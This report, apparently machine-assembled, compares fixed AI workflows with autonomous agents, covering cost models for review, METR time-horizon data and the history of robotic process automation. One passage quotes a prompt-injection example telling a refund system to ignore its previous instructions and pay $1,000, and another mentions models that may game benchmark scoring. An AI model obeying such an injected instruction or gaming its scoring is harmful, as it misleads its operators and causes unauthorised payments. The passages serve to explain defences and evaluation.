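# Will commercial pressure favor fixed AI workflows or autonomous agents?

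## What separates a fixed workflow from an autonomous agent

For decades, companies have automated clerical work mostly by writing down the steps and having software repeat them. With large language models, the text-producing systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, a company can instead connect a model to its email, order records and payment system, state a goal, and let the model choose the steps. Vendors sell both designs in 2026, often for the same job, and buyers must choose one or combine them.

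Fixed workflows and autonomous agents differ in what chooses the next step. In a fixed workflow, people or code set the order of steps in advance, even if a language model carries out some of them. In an autonomous agent, a language model chooses its next actions and tools until it judges that the goal is met. In a hybrid system, code fixes some steps and a model chooses others.

This usage goes back to *Building effective agents*, which Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang wrote in December 2024 for Anthropic, the developer of Claude. *Building effective agents* calls a system a workflow if its models and tools follow predefined code paths, and an agent if the model directs its own process. The agent it describes runs in a simple loop. Software gives the model a goal and a list of tools. The model names a tool, the software runs it and returns the result, and the model reads the result and names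 the next tool. The loop ends when the model has finished or when it reaches a limit, such as a maximum number of rounds.

Some systems don't fit neatly into either category. Schluntz and Zhang classify as a workflow a pattern in which one model breaks a task into subtasks that aren't known beforehand and hands them to other models. Judged by who chooses the next step, that is at least a hybrid. So is the design in *LLM-as-Code* (2026), where a program controls the overall order but the model can use any tool within a step. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* also uses "workflow" differently, to mean the steps a job requires, whoever chooses them, so its agents execute workflows. A product marketed as an "agentic workflow" could therefore be a fixed workflow, an autonomous agent or a hybrid.

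### One refund, four systems

Suppose a customer buys a $60 kettle that arrives cracked and asks for a refund 34 days after the purchase. The shop accepts returns for 30 days.

A rule script would have the customer fill in a form with an order number and a reason from a menu. Code looks up the order, compares the dates, checks the amount against a limit, and pays or refuses. On day 34 it refuses, unless the shop has classed late claims as exceptions, which are cases the rules don't cover and a person handles. The script doesn't process the customer's explanation that the parcel spent three weeks in transit. In return, the shop gets a deterministic system, meaning the same request always produces the same output through the same sequence of actions. It also gets an easy audit trail, a record from which an outsider can reconstruct what the system did and why, because the rules give the reason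 for each decision. Much of the older office automation works this way. Robotic process automation (RPA), for instance, follows scripted rules to operate other programs through their screens, as a clerk would.

A refund workflow can also include one language-model step. The customer writes an ordinary email, and the model returns one label from a short list: damaged, late, unwanted or other. Code does everything else. If the model returns "damaged", the code follows the branch for damaged goods, which allows 90 days, so this customer gets the money. Anthropic's post calls this pattern routing and gives refund requests as an example. *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026) specifies such a step strictly. The program declares the permitted answers before the run and stops if the model returns any other answer,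 and the surrounding software, not the model, picks what follows. The workflow is still fixed because somebody wrote every branch before the email arrived.

A fixed workflow that includes a model step is not fully deterministic, because the model may label the same email differently on another day. *Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026) gives rough figures from cloud network operations at Microsoft. Procedures in pure code are 100% reproducible, fixed procedures with a few model steps about 90%, and procedures in which an agent investigates about 50%.

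A third shop uses an agent with four tools: one to look up orders, one to read shipping records, one to message customers and one to issue refunds. Code holds any refund above $50 until a clerk approves it. The model might check the delivery date, find that the kettle spent three weeks in transit, ask for a photograph, and propose refunding the $60 because the customer had the kettle for only 13 days. With the next cracked kettle, it might ask for the photograph first, or not at all. This is a hybrid system, because code fixes the approval step and the model chooses the rest. OpenAI's guide describes a similar sample agent, with one tool for tracking an order and another for starting a refund, and recommends that people authorize large refunds until confidence in the agent grows.

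The last shop gives its agent only a goal, to settle the complaint fairly and keep the customer, and access to mail, payments and supplier contacts. The agent could refund the money, send a replacement, claim the cost from the carrier, or find nine similar complaints and write to the manufacturer. Nobody listed those steps in advance, so an audit trail has to come entirely from logs of what the agent did.

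The setups also differ in how well they withstand a hostile message. OpenAI's guide gives the example of a user who tells the system to ignore its previous instructions and send a $1,000 refund. The rule script is immune because it takes in no free text. With the labeling step, the worst outcome is that the message goes to the wrong branch, and every branch has its own limits. The agent with four tools may attempt the payment, but the approval rule holds it for a clerk. In the last shop, only the model's judgment can prevent the refund.

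### Freedom, review and breadth

Some people use "autonomous" to mean that a system chooses its own steps, others that nobody checks it, and others that it can do many kinds of work. A system can have any one of these properties without the others.

Whether a system chooses its own steps is separate from whether it has human review, in which a person checks or approves its action or output before it takes effect. A payroll script that runs at two in the morning follows fixed steps and has no reviewer, while a coding agent that must ask before every command chooses all of its steps but needs approval for each one. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which a system is designed to operate without user involvement, and treats it as the developer's decision, whatever the system's abilities. One of its example agents can use only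 a calculator yet runs all day in the background unwatched, while another has many tools but keeps stopping to ask for feedback. This use of "autonomy" differs from "autonomous agent" as defined above, where "autonomous" means that the system chooses its own steps.

Breadth of tasks is also separate from autonomy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, score systems on autonomy and generality independently, each from 0 to 5. A Waymo self-driving car gets 4 for autonomy and 2 for generality, because it needs little oversight but only drives. ChatGPT-3.5, the 2022 chatbot, gets 2 for autonomy and 3 for generality. Like the car, a refund agent can have a lot of autonomy within a narrow job, so a company can adopt agents widely without buying a general-purpose one.

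Treating these properties as one leads to bad inferences from good evidence. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent products, 13 of them platforms for automating business tasks. Six of the 30 can start on a trigger such as a new email and carry out the task with no human involvement, and in that respect they resemble the goal-only refund agent. However, the Index describes the business platforms as typically workflow builders with agent-like actions inside individual steps, so a person may have set much of the order of steps in advance even when no one is involved during the run.

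### Commercial pressure and how to measure its effect

Commercial pressure includes anything that makes one design more profitable than the other. Buyers must pay for model fees, construction, upkeep, reviewers' wages and losses from mistakes, and they compete with rivals who may answer customers faster or at lower cost. Other pressures are sellers' desire for revenue, legal liability when a system causes harm, and insurers' willingness to cover that liability.

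Commercial pressures don't all favor the same design, even within a single sale. A company that sells model access by the token, the small unit of text used for billing, earns more from an agent that reasons through every refund than from a script that calls no model. But some customer-support vendors, according to Anthropic's post, charge only for successful resolutions. They presumably pay for the model themselves, so they have an incentive to use the cheapest design that settles the complaint.

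Which design is "winning" depends on whether one counts deployments, spending, actions or the value of the work done. Malik's system, which handles tens of thousands of network incidents a month, shows how far these measures can diverge. Eight months after launch, about 45% of runs used pure code, 30% used a fixed sequence with some model steps, and 25% went to agents that investigated freely but needed approval to change anything. Malik calls the runs with some model steps "hybrid", but by the test of who chooses the next step they are fixed workflows, which brings the fixed share to three quarters of all runs.

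Agent-led runs account for a much larger share of tokens than of runs. Malik puts an agent-led run at 10,000 to 50,000 tokens and a run with a few model steps at 1,000 to 5,000. If both kinds sit at the same point in their ranges, the agent-led quarter of runs uses about 89% of the tokens. A survey of deployments would count the whole platform once, very likely as an "agent". The value of the work is harder to measure, since diagnosing one unfamiliar outage may be worth more than a hundred routine fixes. It is also unclear how to assign credit for a routine fix that an agent originally discovered.

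Labels distort the count further. The research firm Gartner (2025) calls it "agent washing" when vendors rename existing assistants, robotic process automation and chatbots as agents, and it estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling agentic AI were real. Its announcement did not include the criteria behind that number, so the number is better read as a judgment about the market than as a census. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) concludes that the term has no widely accepted definition and quotes OpenAI's, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". That wording also covers a script that issues refunds overnight. OpenAI's guide excludes such scripts only by adding that a language model must control the execution.

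Surveys of agent adoption may also count fixed workflows as agents. Anthropic's *How enterprises are building AI agents in 2026* (2025) reports that 57% of organizations deploy agents for "multi-stage workflows", a phrase that fits either design. In Sinequa's *The State of Enterprise Agentic AI in 2026*, a software vendor's survey of 740 executives, 51% reported agents in production but only 24% had anything that met Sinequa's definition.

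Loose labels inflate the number of agents, but strict criteria can make the count too low. The index by Staufer and colleagues included only general-purpose products available to the public. Those criteria are sensible for studying influential products, but they exclude a company's in-house refund agent, however freely it chooses its steps. A usable count has to be based on what the model decides during a run, and few published figures are.

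### Four possible outcomes

Fixed workflows could dominate. In that case, companies would try agents, find them too expensive or too hard to take responsibility for, and return to scripts, perhaps with a model handling a few steps. Agents would survive mainly in prototypes and in work where mistakes do little harm.

Alternatively, agents could dominate. The evidence would be companies retiring working scripts for routine, high-volume jobs, such as refunds that fall within policy, because keeping the scripts up to date had become more trouble than letting a model work out each case. Agents taking over research or programming would not be enough, since fixed workflows were never widely used there.

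The two designs could also divide the work by type of task. The script would handle ordinary refunds and the agent would handle disputed ones, with people deciding which refunds go to each. Anthropic's post similarly recommends workflows for well-defined tasks and agents for tasks whose steps nobody can predict. If this happens, each design's share of the work should stabilize once companies have sorted their tasks.

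Or agents could build the workflows. In Malik's system, an agent handles each unfamiliar incident. If the resulting procedure succeeds at least ten times, with the same sequence of actions in 90% of runs and no safety violations, the system turns it into a fixed sequence with a few model steps. After at least 50 more successes and a human review of the logic, it can become pure code. The system can also reverse that last change. When a firmware update changed the format of a command's output and broke one of the coded procedures, the system returned it to the version with model steps until it had run cleanly for a while. This evidence comes from one organization with many recurring faults, and Malik accepts that the benefit would shrink where most incidents are new.

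García-Carrasco and colleagues tested a similar design, in which an agent read records of successful runs and wrote a workflow from them. The workflows solved every new instance in the tests at a small fraction of the agent's cost, but the instances came from only three families of everyday tasks and repeated kinds of request that the agent had already handled. *Compiled AI* (2026) describes a stricter version, in which a model writes the code once, the code must pass security and accuracy checks, and no model helps control the sequence afterward. The idea has also reached commercial products. According to Anthropic's documentation, users of its coding agent, Claude Code, can save a script that the model has written and run it again as a command.

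This outcome and a division by type of task would both show scripts on routine work and agents on the rest at any given moment, but they would change differently over time. If people divide the work, the division changes when somebody decides to write another script. If agents write the scripts, the fixed share of runs should keep rising after the agents arrive, as it did in Malik's system, where it started from zero.

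## How errors, review and volume decide which design is cheaper

Malik's platform moved frequent, familiar procedures into code and kept agents for the rest. Costs explain much of that pattern. A fixed workflow is expensive to build but cheap to run, while an agent is quicker to set up but makes more mistakes or needs more checking. Which design is cheaper for a given job depends on the number of cases, how often each design makes a mistake, and how much a mistake costs.

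### The cost of one case

For a fixed workflow, the average cost per case is:

B/N + x·h + e·L

Here B is the yearly cost of building and maintaining the workflow, including repairs when another program's screens change, and N is the number of cases a year. The exception rate x is the share of cases that go to a person, and h is the cost of that person's time. The error rate e is the share of cases that end in a mistake, and L is the average loss per mistake, including any damages the company owes.

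For an autonomous agent, the cost is:

S/N + a + r·c + e(1 − r·d)L

S is the yearly cost of connecting the agent to its tools, writing its instructions and testing it, and a is the model fee for one case. People review a share r of the cases at a cost of c each, and they catch a share d of the errors in those cases. For the agent, e is the error rate before review.

A hypothetical company pays 100,000 supplier invoices a year. Its workflow costs $200,000 a year, or $2 per invoice. One invoice in five is an exception that takes $15 of a clerk's time, which adds $3 on average. One in a thousand leads to a wrong payment that costs $500, which adds 50 cents. The total is $5.50 per invoice.

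An agent for the same job costs $50,000 a year to set up and 60 cents per invoice in model fees. Human review costs $4 per decision and catches 90% of the errors. If the agent gets 2% of invoices wrong, the total cost per invoice is $6.10 with full review and $11.10 with none. If it gets only 0.5% wrong, the total is $3.60 with no review. The table adds two variations, one with fewer invoices and one with larger losses.

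| Invented example, cost per invoice | Fixed workflow | Agent, 2% errors, full review | Agent, 2% errors, no review | Agent, 0.5% errors, full review | Agent, 0.5% errors, no review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 invoices, $500 loss per error | $5.50 | $6.10 | $11.10 | $5.35 | $3.60 |
| 5,000 invoices, $500 loss per error | $43.50 | $15.60 | $20.60 | $14.85 | $13.10 |
| 100,000 invoices, $10,000 loss per error | $15.00 | $25.10 | $201.10 | $10.10 | $51.10 |

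Low volume makes the workflow more expensive per invoice because its fixed yearly cost is spread over fewer of them. At 5,000 invoices a year, that cost alone is $40 per invoice, and even the agent with 2% errors and full review is far cheaper. The two break even at about 71,000 invoices a year. But if a clerk could process any invoice for $15, the clerk would be slightly cheaper than the agent at $15.60. For an agent to take over small jobs like this one, its setup must also be cheap. If setup cost $10,000 a year instead of $50,000, the same agent would cost $7.60 per invoice.

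High volume doesn't always make the workflow cheaper than the agent. Excluding setup, the agent with 0.5% errors and no review costs $3.10 per invoice and the workflow costs $3.50, so the workflow stays more expensive at any volume. The usual argument that volume favors scripts depends on the script being cheaper to run. Here it isn't, mostly because of the clerks who handle its exceptions.

When an error costs $10,000, the agent with 2% errors, reviewed or not, costs more than the workflow. The agent with 0.5% errors and full review costs $10.10 per invoice, compared with $15.00 for the workflow, whose rare, unchecked errors now account for $10 of that. Reviewing the workflow's payments as well would lower its cost to $10.00. High stakes therefore strengthen the case for review, but they don't alone settle whether the steps should be fixed in advance or chosen by an agent.

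In these formulas, an agent's error rate should count only the mistakes it doesn't flag, because a case it recognizes it can't handle and passes to a clerk costs the company $15, not $500. The formulas also use averages, which don't show how errors cluster. An agent's mistakes are more scattered than a script's. A wrong rule in a script repeats on every matching invoice until somebody notices, which can cause one very large loss but can also make the error easy to find and fix.

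### When review pays for itself

Reviewing a case costs c and prevents an expected loss of e·d·L. Review therefore pays only while the agent's error rate is above

c/(d·L)

In the invoice example, the threshold is $4/(0.9 × $500), or about 0.9%. If an error costs $10,000, it falls to about 0.04%, or one invoice in 2,250.

The formula treats all invoices alike, so if checking one is worth $4, checking every one is. Reviewing only some cases makes sense when the company can tell which are risky. In the refund example, a rule sends payments above $50 to a clerk. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, does something similar with its own test runs. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, software and staff first flag runs in which a model may have gamed the scoring, and several people then check only those runs.

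Because of this threshold, a modest improvement in a model can also reduce costs disproportionately. When the agent's error rate falls from 2% to 0.5%, a company that keeps reviewing saves 75 cents per invoice because there are fewer mistakes. It saves another $1.75 per invoice if it drops the review, which now costs more than the errors it prevents.

The share of errors that reviewers catch is the least certain number in this comparison. Two older experiments suggest that 90% is optimistic, and because they measured people rather than AI models, their results are less outdated than most in this field. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) had 27 radiologists rate mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the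 most experienced group got about 46% right and the inexperienced group about 20%. The radiologists were giving their own ratings, not approving someone else's, so this is an imperfect stand-in for reviewing an agent, but it does suggest that a confident wrong answer sways the reviewer.

Reviewers also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled luggage scans. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. If reviewers of agents behave similarly, the catch rate d falls as the agent makes fewer errors.

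If the reviewers in the invoice example catch 70% of errors instead of 90%, the error rate above which review saves money rises from 0.9% to 1.1%. A company with a 1% error rate should then stop reviewing. A lower catch rate does more damage when each error is expensive. With 2% errors and a $10,000 loss per error, the fully reviewed agent costs about $113 per invoice if reviewers catch 46% of errors, compared with $25.10 if they catch 90%. A company that relies on human approval to make an agent safe enough for expensive decisions should measure its reviewers' catch rate, for instance by planting known errors among the cases.

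### What a run costs

For short, routine cases, model fees matter less than people's time. At an assumed average price of $10 per million tokens, Malik's agent-led runs would cost 10 to 50 cents each, so the 60 cents in the invoice example is slightly above that range. Halving the model fee would save 30 cents per invoice, while halving the time a review takes would save $2.

Open-ended work can cost far more. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some AI researchers spend as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents, which would cover about 38,000 of the invented invoices. Part of the reason is that people use these agents differently. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes researchers who keep agents working throughout the day, often in several sessions at once. OpenAI also develops the models, so its willingness to spend is weak evidence of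 what an ordinary company would pay. Still, the figure shows that the cost of running AI can range from cents to thousands of dollars, and that for long tasks it is now too large to ignore next to wages.

### How small errors add up

An agent's error rate on a whole case depends on how many steps the case takes. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, failures are independent, and any failure ruins the result, the agent will complete a 10-step case correctly about 90% of the time (0.99 to the tenth power) and a 100-step case about 37% of the time. To complete 100 steps with 99% reliability, it would need to get each step right 99.99% of the time.

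Errors also compound in fixed workflows with model steps, but on a smaller scale. If each of five model steps succeeds 99% of the time, all five succeed about 95% of the time. A workflow's designer can limit the number of model steps and use code for everything between them, whereas an agent makes a new decision at every turn.

The calculation underestimates how often agents succeed when they can correct their own mistakes. A coding agent, for example, can run a test, read the error message and try again. If it fails 1% of steps but detects and repairs nine out of ten failures, its effective failure rate is 0.1% per step, and it completes 100 steps about 90% of the time instead of 37%. If it repairs only half, it completes them about 61% of the time.

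An agent can repair a mistake when something in its environment reveals the mistake and the agent can undo it. Program code usually meets both conditions. A payment to the wrong supplier may meet neither, since the bank accepts it and the money may be gone by the time anyone notices. The business tasks that companies most want to automate combine steps that can be repaired with steps that can't. For example, an agent can re-read an order record many times before it sends a payment, but it may not be able to reverse the payment.

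### From a 50% horizon to a 99% one

Evidence on long tasks comes mostly from METR. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and security to do well-specified tasks and records how long their successful attempts take. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve relating the model's success to the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate, usually 50%. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can run. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

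These horizons have grown quickly. In March 2025 the best models had a 50% horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. METR needed the new tasks because the models had become too capable for the old ones. The suite it introduced in January 2026 (METR, 2026) had 228 tasks, only 31 of them eight hours or longer, and METR later warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

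A company paying invoices can't do much with a 50% success rate, so it needs to know what a 27-hour horizon implies for much shorter tasks at much higher reliability. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple conversion. Suppose that an agent which hasn't failed yet always has the same chance of failing in the next minute of work, where a minute means a minute of a skilled person's time. Success then declines like the mass of a radioactive substance:

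success = 2^(−t/T50)

Here t is the task's length and T50 is the 50% horizon, which acts as the agent's half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the probability of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task has a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task.

Solving the equation for t gives the horizon at any success rate p as T50 × ln(p)/ln(0.5). If the 50% horizon is 27 hours, the 80% horizon is about 8.7 hours and the 99% horizon is about 23 minutes. Adding another nine to the success rate divides the horizon by roughly ten, so the 99.9% horizon is a little over two minutes.

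The same model implies a delay between impressive and dependable performance. When METR's data showed horizons doubling every seven months, Ord calculated that the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon. At the newer rate of 3.6 months per doubling, the delay is about 22 months.

Ord checked the model against METR's results for six agents and found that it fit about as well as METR's own curve, with one parameter instead of two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the data, the model predicted an 80% horizon of 19 minutes from a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, a difference within the margin of error. The model fit human results less well. People succeeded on about 50% of tasks lasting an hour and a half, which under a constant failure rate implies about 6% at 12 hours, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time at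 that length. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the average might combine people of different skill levels.

By February 2026, Ord had dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A reanalysis of METR's data with a more flexible curve found that, for every model, the chance of failure per minute fell as a task went on. The new curve raises t/T50 in Ord's formula to a power k, where a k of 1 gives a constant failure rate and a k below 1 gives a declining one. Values of k clustered around 0.6 for AI agents, and the value for people was about 0.37. Agents therefore succeed more often than the original model predicted on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and less often on shorter ones.

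A company processing invoices cares about shorter tasks. The table applies three curves to the same 27-hour horizon. The logistic curve is the kind METR fits, with the 80% horizon set at a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Assumed curve, 50% horizon of 27 hours | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Failures on a ten-minute task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 8.7 hours | 23 minutes | 0.4% |
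| Declining failure rate, k = 0.6 | 4.1 hours | 1.4 minutes | 3.2% |
| Logistic curve | 6.8 hours | 16 minutes | 0.6% |

Suppose each invoice would take a person ten minutes and, generously, that paying invoices is as hard for the agent as software tasks of the same length. With a constant failure rate or the logistic curve, the agent needs no review and is cheaper than the workflow. If the failure rate declines instead, the agent needs full review and costs about $6.70 per invoice, more than the workflow. METR's measurements aren't enough to determine which curve is right. The reanalysis that changed Ord's mind found that the logistic curve fits slightly better. Ord still leaned toward the declining rate because it seemed more plausible before considering the data, but called 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

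METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with task length, and found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. If so, cutting a half-hour job into five-minute pieces would not make each piece much more reliable, contrary to what all three curves imply.

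The 27-hour figure is uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much the results depend on METR's estimates of human time. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if the estimates were systematically off by as much as individual people differ, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and a measured 27 hours could be anywhere from about 12 to 62.

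A falling failure rate could mean that agents repair their mistakes, which would help them on long jobs. It could also mean that METR's tasks vary in difficulty, so the runs that survive the early stages are mostly on easy tasks. Ord raised this possibility in 2025, and METR has evidence for it. GPT-5, a 2025 model, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks close to its time horizon, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

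Failures confined to particular kinds of case are easier for a company to manage than random ones, because it can find out by trial which kinds they are, give the agent the kinds it always gets right, and send the others to people or scripts. But running the agent again won't help on tasks it always fails. Even where another attempt might succeed, retries can be expensive. *Agent Economics*, a rough calculation built on Ord's original model, concludes that hardly any parameter matters except the agent's half-life. On a task four half-lives long, the agent succeeds one time in sixteen, so a success takes sixteen attempts on average. At 60 cents a run that is under $10, but if a person must spend $4 checking each attempt, it is about $74.

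### Tests on real work

METR's tasks are cleaner than most jobs because they come with complete instructions and software can score the results. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. It also found that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of using automatic tests, so a colleague may still send back code that passes every test.

METR's November 2026 update included tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the new AI evaluations that models designed useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimization tasks, and Kinniment and colleagues found them improving on the hard-to-score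 tasks too.

Figures from inside OpenAI suggest how much messiness lowers agents' success rates. Udinmwen reports that the company's agents complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. With a 27-hour half-life, Ord's original model would predict about 93% for a three-hour task, and the version with a declining failure rate would predict about 83%. Success also varied widely with the kind of work. Agents handled 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the software that runs a finished model. These results are compatible with OpenAI's statement in September that its agents could carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, because a system can complete some tasks of that length and still fail half of those that take a few hours.

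Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such figures refute forecasts based on METR's trend. Naam's ratios imply that, at 80% success, the horizon on real internal work was about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google, while an extrapolation from benchmarks gave 26.7 hours for the best models. The comparison is rougher than the precise ratios suggest. The 26.7 hours is an estimate from a general index of model ability, not a METR measurement, and some of the internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone, an objection Naam addresses. But even if the true gap is a tenth as large, a company that estimated its error rate from a benchmark chart would badly underestimate its spending on review.

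*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a smaller test in which the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks that its own staff do. The six included the two models that rank highest on Epoch's capabilities index, but none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

The most direct test of paid work is the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025), which gives agents real projects that clients paid freelancers to do. People judge whether each result is at least as good as the professional's, and the score is the share of projects that pass. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

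A failure rate near 59% would be unacceptable for invoices, but it can be profitable for freelance projects, because the client checks the result anyway. Suppose a freelancer charges $600, and the client tries the agent first and hires the freelancer only if the agent's work isn't good enough. This saves money on average if the agent's run and the check together cost less than the pass rate times $600. At a pass rate of 2.5%, the client can spend up to $15 on the run and the check, which probably wouldn't cover the time spent checking. At 41.3%, the limit rises to almost $250.

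This assumes that the client can tell good work from bad, which is harder for a financial model than for a logo. Hardly anyone wrote scripts to carry out such one-off projects from start to finish, so when agents win this work, they take it from freelancers rather than from fixed workflows. Their gain is therefore little evidence of whether a company should stop using the script that pays its invoices.

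## What robotic process automation showed about fixed workflows

A company that pays its invoices by script may well be using robotic process automation (RPA), software that operates other programs through their screens. RPA spread through back offices in the 2010s. Some companies reported high returns, but many others never got beyond a few software robots. One of the largest RPA vendors is still growing in 2026, though it now sells agents as well. Some people conclude from this history that agents will displace scripts, because a script fails when a button moves, while others conclude that RPA has survived because buyers will pay for steps that never vary.

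### How a robot works and how it breaks

Screen scrapers, which preceded RPA, recorded a user's actions and replayed them. *Robotic Process Automation at Telefónica O2* (Lacity, Willcocks and Craig, 2015) quotes an executive of the RPA vendor Blue Prism who recalled that a screen scraper failed if anyone touched the screen while it was running. Blue Prism's robots work from a configuration instead of a recording. A developer identifies the fields and buttons the robot will need in each program, then sets out the steps and the rules for choosing among them. Developers can reuse these components, such as the login to a billing system, in other robots.

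*Robotic Process Automation* (Lacity, Willcocks and Craig, 2015) gives the example of a robot that handles loan applications. It logs in to an online sales system and copies the applicant's social security number. It enters the number in a credit-reporting system, copies the score, and enters that in a loan-approval system to get an interest rate. Then it applies the lender's rules and sends the customer an approval notice. None of the three systems has to change, because each receives the same input a clerk would type.

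Once a robot passes its tests, the company gives it a login and password, and staff in a control room decide which queue of cases it works on and when. The robot logs every action, so the audit trail is easy to produce. If a case doesn't fit the rules, the robot passes it to a person as an exception.

At a large European utility, for instance, an old mainframe rejected electricity readings that couldn't be right, such as one lower than the previous quarter's. Between 25 and 30 people used to correct these readings by hand. After the utility brought in RPA, robots corrected the readings that could be fixed with clear rules, and staff kept the ones that needed judgment. The plan was to cut the staff by about 60%, leaving 10 to 12 people to handle exceptions.

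Robots break when the programs they use change. If a new version of the billing system adds a menu item or a button, someone has to reconfigure the robot. That kind of failure is often easy to notice, because the robot stops and its queue grows.

A robot can also keep running after its rules have stopped making sense, which is harder to spot. When the British mobile operator O2 let customers preorder the iPhone, some excited customers ordered it several times. A clerk would probably have realized that each wanted only one phone, but the robot shipped them several. Wayne Butterfield, who ran O2's back office, told Lacity and colleagues that the company had to add "common sense" rules that weren't needed when people did the work.

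### Why companies didn't rebuild their systems instead

O2 turned to RPA when cheaper labor no longer helped. From 2004 it moved back-office work to a contractor in India, which had 375 people doing it by 2009. But wages in India were rising, and O2's offshore volume had grown from about 400,000 transactions a month to more than a million. The company first looked for work it could stop doing. Staff had been checking hundreds of thousands of orders for any that hadn't gone out, although the ordering process was 99.99% accurate. Cutting and simplifying such work reduced headcount by 10%.

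In 2010 O2 ran a two-week pilot of software robots on two simple, high-volume jobs: moving a customer's number to a new SIM card, and applying credits to accounts. The robots handled so many transactions so quickly that the fraud team went looking for an intruder. Butterfield, who hadn't told the IT department about the pilot, nearly lost his job.

O2's IT department asked why the company needed robots when it already had software for managing business processes, which connects to the internal logic of other programs instead of their screens. In a comparison, the IT team used that software to automate SIM swaps and a similar job in three weeks, about as long as RPA took. But O2 projected that automating ten processes with RPA would pay for itself in 10 months and bring in nearly £1 million over three years, while the IT team's software would take up to three years to pay back and would only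 break even.

Lacity and colleagues attribute the gap to the people each tool required. The IT tool needed software developers, while the back office could run RPA with members of its own process-improvement team, at no extra cost to its budget. Their time wasn't free, because they could have been improving other processes, so the comparison probably made RPA look cheaper than it was. Still, it shows why departments liked robots, which let them automate their own work within weeks without waiting for anyone to rebuild the underlying systems.

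Even rebuilding a system may not remove the need for robots. The utility installed a new company-wide system and expected to retire the robots that corrected meter readings. But the new system needed a lot of manual work of its own, and the utility had already planned large staff cuts, so it brought the robots back.

### Two early successes

By 2015, both companies ran robots on a large scale.

| | Telefónica O2, April 2015 | European utility, May 2015 |
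|---|---|---|
| Robots | More than 160 | More than 300 |
| Transactions a month | 400,000 to 500,000 | About 1 million |
| Processes automated | 15 core processes | About 25 |
| Share of back-office work | About 35% | About 20 to 25% |
| Stated payback period | 12 months | 12 months |
| Stated return | 650 to 800% over three years | 200% within 12 months |

Blue Prism sponsored the research behind both case studies, and many of the quotations come from vendors' staff. Lacity and colleagues also say they open with the results to convince potential adopters. The cases are therefore better evidence of what RPA can do in favorable conditions than of what a typical buyer got.

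The stated returns are doubtful. If the utility's project earned back twice its cost in a year at an even pace, it would break even after about six months, not twelve. Lacity and colleagues also describe the same 200% as a reduction in costs, but costs can't fall by more than 100%. The utility usually required a 200% return to approve a project, so the figure may partly reflect what staff had to forecast.

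O2's return looks too high to reflect all of the program's costs. Butterfield spoke of savings of two to four million, presumably pounds. If that was the three-year total, a return of 650 to 800% would mean the whole program, including software, servers and staff, cost roughly £250,000 to £600,000, or less than £4,000 per robot. If it was a yearly figure, the cost could have been three times as high. Either way, leaving the cost of the in-house team out of the calculation would help explain the result.

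Two controllers ran the utility's 300 robots, which did the work of about 600 people and typically ran 17 hours a day. Each robot thus did about as much as two clerks working consecutive shifts, which suggests that much of the saving came from long hours and low running costs. At O2, the Indian contractor still had about 250 people on back-office work in 2015, but O2 estimated that it would have needed close to 500 without the robots.

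Both companies were selective about what they automated. O2 automated a process only if that would save the work of at least three full-time employees, and Butterfield said that many of its processes took less than half of one person's time. The utility looked for processes with clear rules, few exceptions, predictable volumes and programs that rarely changed. It often automated only part of a process, sometimes as little as 2% of the tasks.

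### Why many programs stayed small

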